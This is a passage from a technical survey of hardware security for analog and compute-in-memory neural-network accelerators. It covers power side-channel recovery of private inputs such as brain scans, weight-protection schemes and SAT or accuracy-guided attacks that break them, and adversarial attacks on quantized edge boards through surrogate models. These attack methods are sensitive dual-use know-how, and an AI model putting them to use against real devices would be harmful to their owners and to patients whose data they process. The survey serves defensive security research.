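Even perfect knowledge of the input bits gives only 0.92, because each count mixes nine pixels. Noise explains only part of the remaining loss of 0.21 on the better line. Some rows switch more cells than others, which the ideal reconstruction ignores, and peak height only roughly measures the charge that flowed. Rescaling also makes the method sensitive to outliers, since one noise spike twice as high as the largest genuine peak would roughly halve every score and darken the whole picture. The study does not separate these causes. It also evaluates the two lines separately, so combining them might give a better result.

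A similarity of 0.71 does not mean that 71% of the pixels match, or that a doctor would reach the same diagnosis from the copy. The index can also understate the similarity of brain scans, which have large black areas. With its usual settings, noise of about 8 grey levels on a flat background halves the part of the index that compares contrast and structure, even if the anatomy is still easy to see. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues report that both reconstructions show all the characteristic structures of the original.

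All these figures come from one scan, an unusually sharp image from a very powerful scanner. They show that a recognisable image can be recovered from the current, but not how much its quality varies between patients or between copies of the chip.

### From one macro to a whole device

A complete accelerator would make the attack harder, mainly because many macros work at once. If eight of them shared a supply line and processed different parts of the scan, each would contribute an eighth of the variance in the current, so the correlation between one macro's activity and the total would be at most 0.35. An attacker with only one trace of a patient's scan could not average out the other macros' activity.

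The measurement also relied on direct access to both supply lines. A commercial chip might generate the 0.45 V internally, so an attacker could measure only the current into its regulator. Capacitors on the chip and board would also blur the current from successive 5-nanosecond passes. Because the bits run from lowest to highest, part of the peak from one position's highest bit would spill into the next position's lowest bit, where it does little harm. Blurring between the two highest bits would damage the picture more.

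Known timing made it easy to cut the trace into segments. Finding the first layer in a finished product's trace would be harder, but this seems a smaller obstacle than the shared supply because the passes follow a regular clock.

The experiment left most of the array idle. A three-by-three patch of a grey image fills 9 of the 256 rows, or 27 if the software copies it into VGG-16's three colour channels, and the remaining rows receive zeros. A chip that used those rows for other work would add interference to the power measurements. However, VGG-16's first layer has 64 filters and the macro has only 32 columns, so a device would have to process the scan twice or use two macros. Processing it twice would give the attacker a second measurement of the same private image.

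The macro had no countermeasures. Ulm University's *Secure mixed signal neural networks*, which describes the project behind the study, lists countermeasures and fault injection among the project's aims.

### Reading results from the converters

Nobody seems to have extracted weights from a fabricated analog accelerator through its power consumption. The closest measurements concern the converters.

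Jeong, Chandrakasan and Lee (2020), in *S2ADC*, used power measurements to attack a 12-bit analog-to-digital converter that they had made in a 65-nanometre process. The converter determines its output one bit at a time by comparing the input with a series of reference voltages. They trained a small neural network for each output bit, using 500,000 conversions on one copy of the chip, then used the networks to infer the outputs of three other copies. They recovered every bit except the lowest correctly more than 99% of the time. When one of these three copies digitised a recorded heartbeat, the error in the recovered signal rounded to zero over 50,000 readings.

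The same method worked on all but the last two bits of two commercial 12-bit converters from different manufacturers. An attacker can therefore buy a copy of a converter, learn how its current varies with its output, and use that knowledge on the victim's device. Sapui's simulated template attack would also need what is learned on one device to apply to another.

Jeong and colleagues also built a defence that supplies each part of the converter from small on-chip capacitors and drains them to a fixed voltage before recharging. Even after the attackers retrained on the protected chip, their accuracy on most bits was little better than chance. The defence nearly doubled the converter's power consumption, from 83.2 to 158.5 microwatts.

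Siyadatzadeh, Mehrafrooz and colleagues (2025) propose in *TraceFormer* to recover weights from converter outputs by switching on one row of the crossbar at a time, so that each column carries the current of a single cell. The converter digitises the columns one after another, and the attacker infers the outputs from the converter's power trace.

For that step, they used a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They trained it on 100 traces for each of the 256 possible outputs of an 8-bit converter. On new traces it was 93% accurate, compared with 84% for the next best network and 64% for the worst.

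How much an attacker gains depends on what the 93% figure measures, which the paper does not define. The transformer predicts each bit separately. If 93% is the per-bit accuracy and errors are independent, only about 56% of the 8-bit values would be entirely correct. Repeating the measurement would reduce random errors, but it would not correct a value that the transformer predicts incorrectly every time.

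Siyadatzadeh and colleagues trained the transformer at 0.9 V and a 40 MHz clock, then tested it at four supply voltages from 0.8 to 1.1 V and at clock speeds of 20, 40 and 80 MHz. They report that its accuracy stayed very high while the next two networks lost much of theirs, although they give these results only as bar charts. This is evidence that small differences in operating conditions would not stop an attacker, but they did not test a second copy of the hardware.

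### The emulated parts of TraceFormer

TraceFormer's converter is the oscillator type that Goudzwaard also attacked. The researchers measured the power of an FPGA (a chip with reconfigurable logic circuits) that ran only the converter's digital part, which counts the oscillations. A separate microcontroller imitated the oscillator by sending pulses to the counter. The setup had no crossbar or stored weights, so the experiment tested how well a power trace reveals a count. The researchers addressed the isolation of weights only by calculation.

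Real pulses would come from a noisy array, and the oscillator would add its own current to the trace. That current might help the attacker, since it also depends on the input. The converter's range is probably the more serious problem. If an 8-bit converter covered the largest possible sum of 256 rows, a single cell would produce at most about one step. Designers normally choose a narrower range because such large sums are rare. If the range were a sixteenth of the maximum, the strongest cell would produce about 16 steps, enough to tell coarse weights apart but far from 8-bit precision. The weakest cells might not register at all, as in the simulated trojan attack by Wu and colleagues.

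If these problems proved manageable, measurement time would not protect the weights. Each trace lasts just under 10 microseconds, so 100 traces for each of the 65,536 cells in a 256-by-256 array would take about a minute. The attacker would still need full control of the array's inputs. TraceFormer assumes this control, but in an ordinary product an attacker would have it only for the first layer.

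*TraceFormer* also argues that analog computation causes little switching, so the converters are the weak point. This does not hold for the charge-domain macro. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues measured the lines that supply the voltages for the cells' results, and charging those cells draws current that depends on the data. Protecting only the converters would therefore leave the brain scan exposed.

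### Simulated attacks still without an analog measurement

The DATE measurement supports PowerGAN's central claim that the first layer's power consumption reveals the input image. However, the measurement was on capacitor-based hardware, whereas PowerGAN simulated RRAM. No one has yet measured how much of the detail in a resistive crossbar's current is preserved through the wiring and power supply of a fabricated accelerator.

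Experiments on commercial memory chips show that some of the same cell types leak information when they store ordinary bits. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (2025) describes an attack that recovered a secret key from magnetic memory using 15 power traces of read operations, and another that extracted an AES key from phase-change memory using a few hundred. In *DExiM*, Awal and Rahman (2025) measured the impedance of the power network in commercial resistive, ferroelectric and magnetic memories. The impedance depended on the stored data, even between values with the same number of 1s. This could matter for weights that stay in place, but detecting a statistically significant difference between bit patterns falls far short of measuring the conductance of one analog cell.

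The measured evidence for theft of a network's architecture comes from digital hardware. Sorrentino and colleagues point out that the RRAM attack that recovered LeNet remains untested on fabricated hardware. They contrast it with MERCURY, which used voltage traces from an FPGA prototype of an NVIDIA accelerator to recover network structures with an error rate below 1%. Digital arrays that compute inside their memory also leak information on real silicon. According to MIT News' *This tiny chip can safeguard user data while enabling efficient computing*, about 5,000 samples were enough to steal information from an unprotected one.

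Measured attacks on digital accelerators have continued to improve. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) reconstructs colour images without a probe, using voltage fluctuations that the attacker senses from elsewhere on the same chip. One version of the attack uses each pixel's Hamming weight, the number of its bits equal to 1, which does not track brightness well. Values of 127 and 128 look almost identical, but the first has seven bits equal to 1 and the second has only one. An attacker does not face this problem with the analog macro, which processes the bits in separate passes and so reveals which bit each current peak belongs to. A digital accelerator that handles one bit at a time could leak in the same way, so this advantage comes from the order of the calculation, not from analog arithmetic.

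## Circuits that protect stored weights

An attacker who can open a chip with non-volatile cells may not need power measurements, because they can read the weights directly and copy them to another chip. Conventional devices prevent this by encrypting their memory. *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) explains that encryption suits analog arrays badly because a cipher removes any simple relation between the stored numbers and the original ones, so the summed currents through encrypted cells are not a useful result. The chip would have to read the cells row by row, decrypt them and multiply in digital logic, which is slow and loses the efficiency of computing in memory.

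Without encryption, the cells hold the weights as plaintext. Probing one cell in a dense array may damage its neighbours, so an attacker may prefer to probe the ADC that the chip uses during programming. Huang and colleagues also consider an attacker who only runs the chip and collects its outputs as training data. This attacker needs no probe but still has to train a new network.

Designers have looked for changes to the weights that the array can undo while it multiplies. The array can reorder rows, swap signs or ignore extra cells with almost no overhead. These operations protect the weights much less than a cipher would, since a reordered array, for example, still contains every original row.

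### Shuffled rows and false rows

In the two-by-two crossbar, the first row held 10 and 40 µS, the second held 30 and 20 µS, and inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 V gave column currents of 5 and 10 µA. Suppose the owner stores the two rows in the opposite order. A chip with the key also swaps the voltages and gets 5 and 10 µA again. A thief who doesn't know about the swap gets 7 and 8 µA, so the pair's output is −1 µA instead of −5 µA.

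Huang and colleagues shuffle the channels that pass from one layer to the next. An SRAM array stores the correct order, with a single 1 in each column to pick the value for one row of the weight array. The owner keeps the order on a server and sends it to the chip after a successful login, and the SRAM loses it when the power goes off. In simulations of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, shuffling one layer reduced accuracy to below 20% for anyone using a random order.

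The shuffling array is 1.2 times as large as the 128-by-128 resistive array it serves, including the converters and other circuits around each. It takes 1.4 nanoseconds per step, compared with 146 nanoseconds for the resistive array, so several resistive arrays can share it. Even with sharing, shuffling every layer would add about 50% to the area of a chip with 2-bit weights. Huang and colleagues recommend shuffling only the two most significant bits of each weight in one early layer. The first layer is unsuitable because a colour image has three channels, which can be arranged in only six orders.

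False rows make a short list of channels harder for an attacker to sort. In the small crossbar, a third row of 25 and 35 µS would look like real weights, but it adds no current to the columns if the chip always keeps it at 0 V. Huang and colleagues tried 16 false rows among 32 real ones. False rows work only if the attacker can't see the row voltages, because a row that never receives an input is easy to discard.

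*Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) describes a way to shuffle with less hardware. A keyed permutor sits between the inputs and the rows and swaps rows in groups of three. The swapping circuit increases the transistor count of a 128-by-128 array by 2.34%. When the permutor was simulated together with a watermark on a 256-by-128 array, power rose by 9.8% and delay by 5.5%, while the column currents fell by 8.8%. The simulated weights didn't come from a trained network, so the results don't show how the lower currents would affect accuracy.

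The watermark consists of two extra columns with a fixed pattern of conductances. If such a column held 40 and 10 µS, test voltages of 0.2 and 0.1 V would produce 9 µA, and the owner could check for that current in a suspected copy. Rahman and Burleson disguise the columns with dummy activity and allow them to be placed anywhere in the array. A watermark may help prove theft but doesn't prevent it. It also seems easy to leave out of a copy, because the watermark columns don't contribute to the network's output and a thief who works out which columns do can copy only those.

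### Encrypted bits and signs

The simplest encryption that an array can undo by itself is to store the exclusive-or (XOR) of each weight bit and a key bit. If both bits are 1, for example, the chip stores 0. Many arrays keep each bit in a pair of cells with opposite states, so the key bit can select which cell the chip reads, and the chip decrypts the weight as it multiplies. In *IMCE*, Shao, Fu and colleagues describe XOR encoding as data encryption for unattended edge devices. In *In-Situ Encrypted NAND FeFET Array for Secure Storage and Compute-in-Memory*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues built encryption and decryption into dense ferroelectric memory that can also compute.

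XOR encryption is unbreakable when every weight bit has its own random key bit, but the key is then as large as the model, so designers tend to reuse key bits. If one key bit covers a row of 128 binary cells, an attacker who reads the row knows that it contains either the true weights or their exact opposites, and has only one unknown bit to guess instead of 128.

*Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Rajendran, Deb and Chattopadhyay, 2025) describes how sign changes work when all weights and inputs are +1 or −1. Each column produces a sum $y$, and a comparator outputs +1 if $y$ is at least some threshold $B$ and −1 otherwise. If the column's key bit is 1, the owner stores every weight in the column with the opposite sign and replaces the threshold with $2 - B$, and the chip reverses the comparator's output.

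For example, weights of +1, +1, −1 and +1 with inputs of +1, −1, −1 and +1 give a sum of 2. This meets the threshold of 2, so the answer is +1. The encrypted column has a sum of −2 and a threshold of 0, so the comparator outputs −1 and the chip reverses it to +1. Without the added 2, the encrypted threshold would be −2, equal to the sum, so the comparator would output +1 and the chip would reverse it to −1, which is wrong. The correction works for every input because sums and thresholds are always even in this design.

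Row encryption is simpler, because reversing the signs of both an input and its weights leaves each product unchanged. Rajendran and colleagues combine sign changes with swapped rows or columns, using a key from a physical unclonable function (PUF). They simulated a handwritten-digit classifier that was 96.74% accurate. Without the key, accuracy fell to between 7.66% and 13.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The added switches and XOR gates increase power use by less than 1%.

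### Weights that fit only one chip

Variation between chips can also protect weights without a digital key. In their second defence, Huang and colleagues retrain the network after manufacture to fit the errors of one chip's ADCs. They chose the ADCs because their errors are set at manufacture, whereas careful programming can reduce errors in the cells. A successive-approximation ADC ties the network more closely to the chip than a flash ADC does, because it uses one comparator repeatedly and all its errors are in the same direction. A 5-bit flash ADC has 31 comparators, whose independent errors partly cancel.

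Retraining brought the simulated network's accuracy back to about 91%, compared with 92% in exact software. The same weights gave only 40% to 70% accuracy on other simulated chips. For every chip sold, the owner has to run one or two passes through 50,000 training images, using the chip itself to compute the outputs.

But a thief could presumably retrain the network too. The stolen weights are a good starting point, and the outputs of the victim's chip can replace missing labels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the thief could also sell the weights as software, though the network would still be adjusted for one chip's converters.

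In *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory*, Park, Koo and colleagues (2026) make the chip-specific part a layer of the network. A weak erase operation on commercial flash memory leaves a random conductance pattern that nobody can reproduce on another chip. They train the other layers to work with that pattern. Their training method suits flash arrays because it computes only forwards through the network, without the step in ordinary training that sends corrections backwards.

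Repeated reading slowly degrades some memristors, and the *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-Based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* describes designs that use this wear to limit copying. Someone who queries a stolen chip thousands of times would get steadily worse answers. The legitimate owner's chip also degrades with use, so the owner must refresh the weights, which uses energy and interrupts the device. The survey also covers designs that encrypt only the most important weights, to limit the time spent on decryption.

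### Solving for the key

Most of these studies measure how badly a thief does without the key. This is a poor test of security because a competent thief would try to find the key.

Attackers have a well-developed method for finding a circuit's secret key. It comes from logic locking, in which designers add gates that make a digital circuit work only with the right key. *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking* (2022) describes the method. The attacker has the locked circuit's design and a working chip. They write the circuit as a logical formula with the key as the unknown, and give it to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that finds values that make a formula true. The solver looks for an input on which two possible keys would give different outputs. The attacker runs this input on the working chip and rules out every key that would give a different output from the chip's.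 These steps repeat until no input can distinguish the remaining keys, and any of those keys will then make the circuit work correctly.

Suppose a column has three binary weights, and the chip outputs 1 if at least two of its active inputs have a weight of 1. The thief has read the stored bits, 1, 0 and 1, but not the three XOR key bits, so there are eight possible keys. The solver selects the first two inputs to switch on, and the chip outputs 1, so the first two weights must both be 1. That leaves two keys. The solver then selects the last two inputs, and the chip outputs 0, so the third weight is 0. The weights are 1, 1 and 0, and the key is 0, 1 and 1.

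*Efficacy of Satisfiability Based Attacks* (2020) explains why the number of keys is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. Several keys can behave identically, and the attack eliminates them in groups. In the example, the four keys that produce at most one weight of 1 can never make the column output 1. No query can tell these four apart, and the thief doesn't need to, so the eight keys form only five groups.

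*CiMSAT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses SAT analysis to attack the defences of compute-in-memory architectures. The method suits these defences because reordering, sign changes and XOR are simple logical operations, and sums of small whole numbers can also be expressed as logic. An attacker needs the protected weights, knowledge of how the circuit applies the key, and a working chip to query. Someone with physical possession of an edge device can obtain all three.

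The attack is harder when the attacker sees only the final output of a deep network, because the formula must then cover every layer at once. Analog noise also makes it harder, because one wrong output can rule out the correct key. The attacker can remove most of the read noise by repeating each query, and can include a margin in the formula for fixed errors in the cells. Noise therefore slows the attack, but the circuit still needs a strong key.

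A thief can find some keys without a solver. The keyed permutor of Rahman and Burleson has about 2<sup>109</sup> keys, which matches 42 groups of three rows with six possible orders each. If the circuit fixes which rows belong together and the thief can test one group at a time, 6 × 42 = 252 trials are enough. A complete shuffle of 128 rows has about 4 × 10<sup>215</sup> possible orders, but a thief who has read the weights and can drive each of the layer's inputs separately can still recover the order. Driving one input produces the column currents of one stored row, so 128 measurements are enough unless some rows are too similar to tell apart.

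*Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) describes an attack that recovers a PUF key one bit at a time by observing the network's accuracy. The target was a protected binarized network of the same family as the one by Rajendran and colleagues. If each correct bit slightly improves accuracy, the attacker can find a 784-bit key in hundreds or low thousands of tests instead of up to 2<sup>784</sup> guesses. On handwritten digits, the attack took a couple of minutes to recover 85% of the key and produced a network with 93% accuracy, compared with 96% for the original. The wrong bits evidently had little effect on accuracy.

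The simulations by Huang and colleagues suggest a similar risk, because the network's accuracy was too high for the shuffle to count as secure when half of the 128 channels were in the right place. They considered this acceptable because a random order is so unlikely to get that many right. Their upper limit on the chance of $n$ correct positions simplifies to $1/n!$, which is less than 1 in 10<sup>89</sup> for 64 positions. But a thief doesn't have to guess at random. If partly correct keys give higher accuracy, a thief can use that to search for the right order, keeping every change that raises the accuracy.

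Power measurements can bypass these keys. With the correct key, a shuffled or sign-encrypted array must produce the same results as an unprotected one, and it draws much the same currents. An attacker who applies a voltage to one input of the first layer can therefore still measure the total conductance attached to that input, wherever its row is.

### Prototypes in resistive and magnetic memory

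*Physical unclonable in-memory computing* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes RePACK, a scheme designed to hide a network's weights, inputs and structure, which the researchers implemented on a 40-nanometre RRAM chip. A PUF made from the chip's own memory rearranges the data, using a code that sorts it into two groups. According to Peking University, where the researchers work, the rearrangement takes no extra clock cycles.

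Yue and colleagues calculate that a thief faces 5.77 × 10<sup>75</sup> possibilities for a core with 128 columns, which is the number of ways to choose 128 items from 256. Chen, Han and colleagues, who built a competing chip at the same university, instead calculate the figure for RePACK as the number of ways to choose 64 items from 128, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>37</sup>. The difference may come from counting two physical columns for each logical one. The two figures are equivalent to key lengths of about 252 and 124 bits. Both are too large for a thief to try every possibility, but neither measures how many queries a solver would need.

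The PUF in such a chip has to be very reliable, because a wrong bit sends data to the wrong place. After 100 million read cycles, the group found no errors in about 147,000 bits and reported an error rate below 6.78 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. That figure is one divided by the number of bits, but when a test finds no errors, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is about three times as high. The group also tested the PUF at different supply voltages and temperatures and after long baking.

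*Physically unclonable memristor-based compute-in-memory chip for secure AI*, by Chen and colleagues, describes a 28-nanometre chip with 576 kilobits of RRAM that uses three keys. One digital key reverses the signs of weights. Another changes their magnitudes by setting the gate voltage of the transistor in series with each memory cell. The third key is analog and consists of the small differences between those transistors, so it is never transmitted.

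In a hypothetical example of the analog key, a cell should pass 8 µA at 0.2 V, which requires a total resistance of 25 kilohms. If its transistor contributes 5 kilohms, the programming circuit sets the memristor to 20 kilohms. A thief copies the memristor's resistance exactly, but the transistor in the copy contributes 10 kilohms, so the current is only 6.7 µA. Real transistors differ in the voltage at which they switch on. Chen and colleagues measured this voltage for groups of 256 transistors in different positions and on different chips.

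Chen and colleagues tested the chip on a small network that sorts heart signals into five categories. Copies stayed below 40% accuracy even when the thief had both digital keys and all the encrypted weights. The original chip used 14.6 nanojoules for the multiplications in one classification and consumed over a thousand times less power than conventional digital platforms. The team also trained the network with device noise and adjusted it on the chip, and they report that this largely made up for the accuracy lost to device errors.

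The analog key protects against copying resistances, but a thief might still be able to copy the chip's behaviour. During programming, the maker checks each cell's current through that cell's own transistor. A thief who has the digital keys and can switch on one row at a time could record the same currents on the stolen chip, then program a blank chip until its currents match. This requires more access than reading resistances, but not much more than the attack Chen and colleagues tested.

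*Secure computing with MRAM* (Cai, Liu and Yang, 2023) describes a 2023 magnetic-memory macro that combines a PUF with computing in memory. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the macro is by far the largest of the protected arrays, with 6.6 megabits in a 22-nanometre process. It uses a 288-bit code and the standard hash function SHA-256, and each encrypted weight is a single bit. The code has about 5 × 10<sup>86</sup> possible values, a count with the same limited meaning as RePACK's.

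*A Monolithic Reconfigurable RRAM CIM Array* (2025) presents SCIM, a resistive memory chip that runs PRESENT, a published block cipher for small devices, inside the array. The strength of the encryption therefore doesn't depend on a new scheme that few people have examined. The same array also acts as a physical unclonable function (PUF), generates random numbers at 357 million bits a second and computes ordinary matrix-vector products. The PUF responses of two chips differ in 49.87% of their bits, close to the ideal of 50%.

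Sharing one array shrinks the area by 69.1%, and running PRESENT in the array reduces its latency by 25.9% and its energy by about 92%. These savings are relative to less integrated designs with the same security, so they don't measure the overhead compared with an unprotected accelerator. The dilemma that Huang and colleagues described also remains, because PRESENT scrambles 64 bits together and the chip has to decrypt weights before it can multiply by them. An integrated cipher makes decryption faster and less energy-intensive and keeps the data inside the chip, but the plain weights must still exist somewhere while the network runs.

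### What masking costs

*A Secure Digital In-Memory Compute (IMC) Macro* (Ashok, Maji and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital chip from MIT and IBM with the most thoroughly tested protection against power analysis in this group. The chip uses masking, which splits every secret bit into three shares whose XOR is the original bit. A 1 becomes either three 1s or one 1 and two 0s in any order, while a 0 becomes either three 0s or two 1s and one 0 in any order. In both cases, the shares contain 1.5 ones on average, with the same spread around that average. An attacker therefore sees no difference in average power and has to compare finer features of the distribution, which takes far more traces.

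The chip must also compute without ever bringing the three shares together. The standard way to multiply two bits $b$ and $c$ in this form is

$$\begin{aligned} t_1 &= b_2c_2 \oplus b_2c_3 \oplus b_3c_2 \\ t_2 &= b_3c_3 \oplus b_3c_1 \oplus b_1c_3 \\ t_3 &= b_1c_1 \oplus b_1c_2 \oplus b_2c_1 \end{aligned}$$

where $\oplus$ stands for XOR. Each line leaves out one share of both bits, so no part of the circuit ever handles a complete secret. One multiplication has become nine, and the adders grow as well. Many masked circuits also need fresh random bits in every clock cycle, but Ashok and colleagues chose adders that work without them.

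They measured the overhead on a 14-nanometre chip with 4-bit weights, in trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W) and per square millimetre.

| Input precision | Measure | Unprotected | Protected | Cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | TOPS/W | 90.2 | 6.94 | 13 |
| 1 bit | TOPS/mm² | 3.01 | 0.49 | 6 |
| 8 bits | TOPS/W | 14.4 | 0.89 | 16 |
| 8 bits | TOPS/mm² | 0.67 | 0.061 | 11 |

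The network loses no accuracy, because the arithmetic is exact. Neither a correlation attack nor a leakage test succeeded within a million traces, even though the conditions favoured the attacker. MIT had put the figure for an unprotected digital array at about 5,000 traces. Weaker protection can use much less energy. Ashok and colleagues list a conventional accelerator that shuffles its operations and balances its power, which multiplies its energy use by 1.76. It withstood a correlation attack for more than 200 million traces, although a leakage test detected a signal at 55 million.

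The macro also resists an attacker who probes the memory bus. The model arrives encrypted with ASCON, a cipher for small devices, and the macro decrypts it in masked circuits. The key comes from a PUF that reuses the macro's SRAM cells, reading them several times and taking the majority value. The macro avoids the dilemma of the non-volatile array because it decrypts the weights once, when it loads them, and the SRAM loses them when the power goes off. A resistive array would have to rewrite its cells at every start to do the same, which would wear them out and remove one of the main reasons for using them.

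Masking doesn't work for analog sums, because the shares must be combined by XOR, but currents on a wire add. The shares 0, 1 and 1 represent a 0, but three cells storing them would deliver two units of current.

A designer could instead hide the inputs by adding random voltages to them, running the array again with only the random voltages, and subtracting the second output from the first to get the correct result. In the small crossbar, each row has a total conductance of 50 µS, so inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 V draw 15 µA. With random additions of 0.05 and 0.03 V, the first run draws 19 µA and the second draws 4 µA. Supply current is also linear in the input voltages, so an attacker can subtract the two currents and recover the original 15 µA.

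Splitting each weight between two cells has a similar flaw, because the currents of both cells add up again at the supply pin. The owner would also have to rewrite the cells regularly to keep the split random. Analog designers are therefore left mostly with noise, dummy currents and balanced circuits, which make the signal harder to detect but still leave it dependent on the secret weights. Ashok and colleagues compare four secure chips, including their own, and the one analog chip among them protects only against bus probing.

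### Costs and attackers compared

The designs protect against different attackers, and their teams report costs in ways that are hard to put on one scale.

| Design | Evidence | Attacker it should stop | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining and channel shuffle (Huang and colleagues) | Simulation | One who copies weights or collects answers | About 1 point of accuracy; up to about 50% more area if every layer is shuffled |
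| Sign changes and swaps (Rajendran and colleagues) | Simulation | One who reads the cells but not the PUF | Less than 1% more power; no loss of accuracy |
| Keyed permutor and watermark (Rahman and Burleson) | Simulation | One who reads the cells | 9.8% more power and 5.5% more delay |
| RePACK (Yue and colleagues) | 40 nm chip | One who extracts weights, inputs or structure | No extra clock cycles |
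| Three-key chip (Chen and colleagues) | 28 nm chip | One who clones the chip, even with the digital keys | 3.20 TOPS/W in total, with no unprotected version for comparison |
| SCIM (*A Monolithic Reconfigurable RRAM CIM Array*) | RRAM chip | One who reads stored data | 69.1% less area than separate security blocks |
| Masked digital macro (Ashok and colleagues) | 14 nm chip | One who measures power or probes the bus | 13 to 16 times the energy; no loss of accuracy |

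The low-overhead designs protect against an attacker who reads the cells but does not recover the key. Masking adds more overhead because it is meant to withstand an attacker who measures the running chip a million times. An analog chip with a reordering key therefore has less overhead than the masked macro but does not provide equivalent protection.

Protection against copying can also cancel the efficiency advantage of analog computing. The chip by Chen and colleagues reaches 3.20 TOPS/W with 6-bit inputs and 3-bit weights. The masked digital macro, with 8-bit inputs, reaches 0.89 TOPS/W with protection and 14.4 TOPS/W without it. Because the digital macro has a newer manufacturing process and a lower supply voltage, the comparison doesn't isolate how much the keys reduce efficiency.

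Nobody outside the design teams seems to have published an attack on any of these physical chips, though an outside attack on the PUF-keyed binarized network recovered most of its key within minutes. Even a keyed PUF chip may be vulnerable through the PUF itself, since Shao and colleagues point out that machine learning can predict the responses of several common designs. Rajendran and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker never sees a response, which only a test on a finished chip could check.

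## Adversarial inputs on commercial edge boards

Commercial edge boards are digital. They store weights as integers and always produce the same output for the same input. Researchers can attack them cheaply and compare results on standard networks, so these boards provide the best evidence on how adversarial inputs affect edge hardware. Like analog chips, they run a slightly different network from the one the developer trained, but the difference comes from rounding.

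### How 8-bit rounding flattens gradients

Many edge devices run on microcontrollers, small processors with very little memory. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) gives the example of a chip with at most 384 kilobytes of working memory and 2 megabytes of permanent storage. Developers usually train networks with 32-bit numbers and then quantize them, rounding the weights and the values passed between layers to 8-bit integers. This cuts the memory needed for the weights and values to a quarter.

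Suppose the board rounds values to the nearest 0.02. Every value between 0.49 and 0.51 then becomes 0.50, so a small change to the input may have no effect. An attacker who can't see the weights can estimate a slope by moving an input value up and down by, say, 0.0001 and dividing the difference between the two outputs by 0.0002. If the true slope is 1, about 99 of 100 such estimates are 0, because both outputs round to the same number. In the remaining one, the outputs fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and differ by 0.02, which gives a slope of 100. The average of many estimates is therefore close to the true slope, but a single estimate is almost useless.

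Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, measured this effect on networks for Arm microcontrollers. They estimated gradients for a CIFAR-10 classifier and found that 70.20% of the entries were zero in the 32-bit version and 88.18% in the 8-bit version. They then ran ten attacks on this classifier, a person detector and a network that recognises coffee plant diseases. The table gives some results for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier. Pixel brightness ranges from 0 to 1.

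| Attack | What the attacker used | Largest pixel change | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 | 87.5 |
| ZOO | Scores of the 8-bit network | 0 | 87.5 |
| Square | Scores of the 8-bit network | 0.01 | 82.3 |
| GeoDA | Labels from the 8-bit network | 0.08 | 13.0 |
| Boundary | Labels from the 8-bit network | 0.08 | 6.5 |
| Square | Scores of the 32-bit original | 0.01 | 29.9 |
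| AutoAttack | Weights of the 32-bit original | Below 0.005 | 9.8 |

ZOO estimates slopes from the network's scores, much as in the example above. It cut the 32-bit network's accuracy to 24.7%, but on the 8-bit network it found no slope to follow and left every image unchanged. Square tries changes without estimating slopes and keeps only those that make the scores worse. An 8-bit score has only 256 possible values, so many useful changes probably didn't alter the scores.

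When Costa and Pinto prepared the Square images on the 32-bit original instead of the 8-bit network, the 8-bit network's accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 29.9%. An attack that does better when prepared on a substitute than on the real target is a typical sign of gradient masking. The two attacks above, used alone, would have suggested that rounding protects the network.

Costa and Pinto also conclude that rounding moves the images further from the boundary between classes, because attacks on the 8-bit network needed larger changes. The Boundary attack, for example, changed images by an average Euclidean length of 1.38, compared with 0.19 on the 32-bit network. Their AutoAttack result seems to contradict this conclusion. AutoAttack fooled the 8-bit network on most images with an average length of only 0.17, so the boundary must be at least that close. The Boundary attack probably made larger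 changes because it searches poorly when rounding makes the network's output change in steps.

Adversarial images reportedly transfer poorly from the 32-bit network to the 8-bit one, but this depends on the attack. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, left the 8-bit network with 78.4% accuracy. Its images lie so close to the boundary that rounding can push them back across it. AutoAttack's images lie further past the boundary and transferred almost perfectly.

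Costa and Pinto partly blame misaligned gradients, since the gradients of the 32-bit and quantized CIFAR-10 networks had an average cosine similarity of 0, which means they were unrelated. However, the similarity was also 0 for a 16-bit version, even though PGD images from the 32-bit network reduced its accuracy as much as the 32-bit network's. Unrelated gradients would not produce that result, so the similarity measurement may be unreliable.

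### Copying the network through its answers

An attacker in the field rarely has the original 32-bit network. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a copy trained on the device's decisions. In the paper, the attacker has the device for a limited time, bypasses the camera and sends images directly to the sensor interface. The device reveals only its decision, for instance by switching on an output pin when it detects a person. The attacker doesn't know the network's weights or structure, but knows that it uses 8-bit integers and has unlabelled images similar to its training images.

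The attacker sends 50,000 images to the device and records the label it gives each one. The attacker then trains a surrogate model on these pairs, starting from a standard network pretrained on ImageNet and making ten passes through the new data. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the surrogates gave the same label as the device on 82.7% to 83.8% of images.

The surrogate runs on the attacker's own computer in floating-point arithmetic, so its gradients are smooth and exact. Huckelberry and colleagues ran PGD on it with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and gave the resulting images to the 8-bit target. On 1,000 test images, the target's accuracy fell from 85.30% to 38.00%, an attack success rate of roughly 55%. (Their description of the copying step gives the starting accuracy as 84.30%.) The single-step fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy to 50.00%.

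A surrogate that disagrees with the target on one image in six can still be good enough for the attack, which only requires the two networks to have similar boundaries between classes. A change that moves an image well past the surrogate's boundary will often move it past the target's too.

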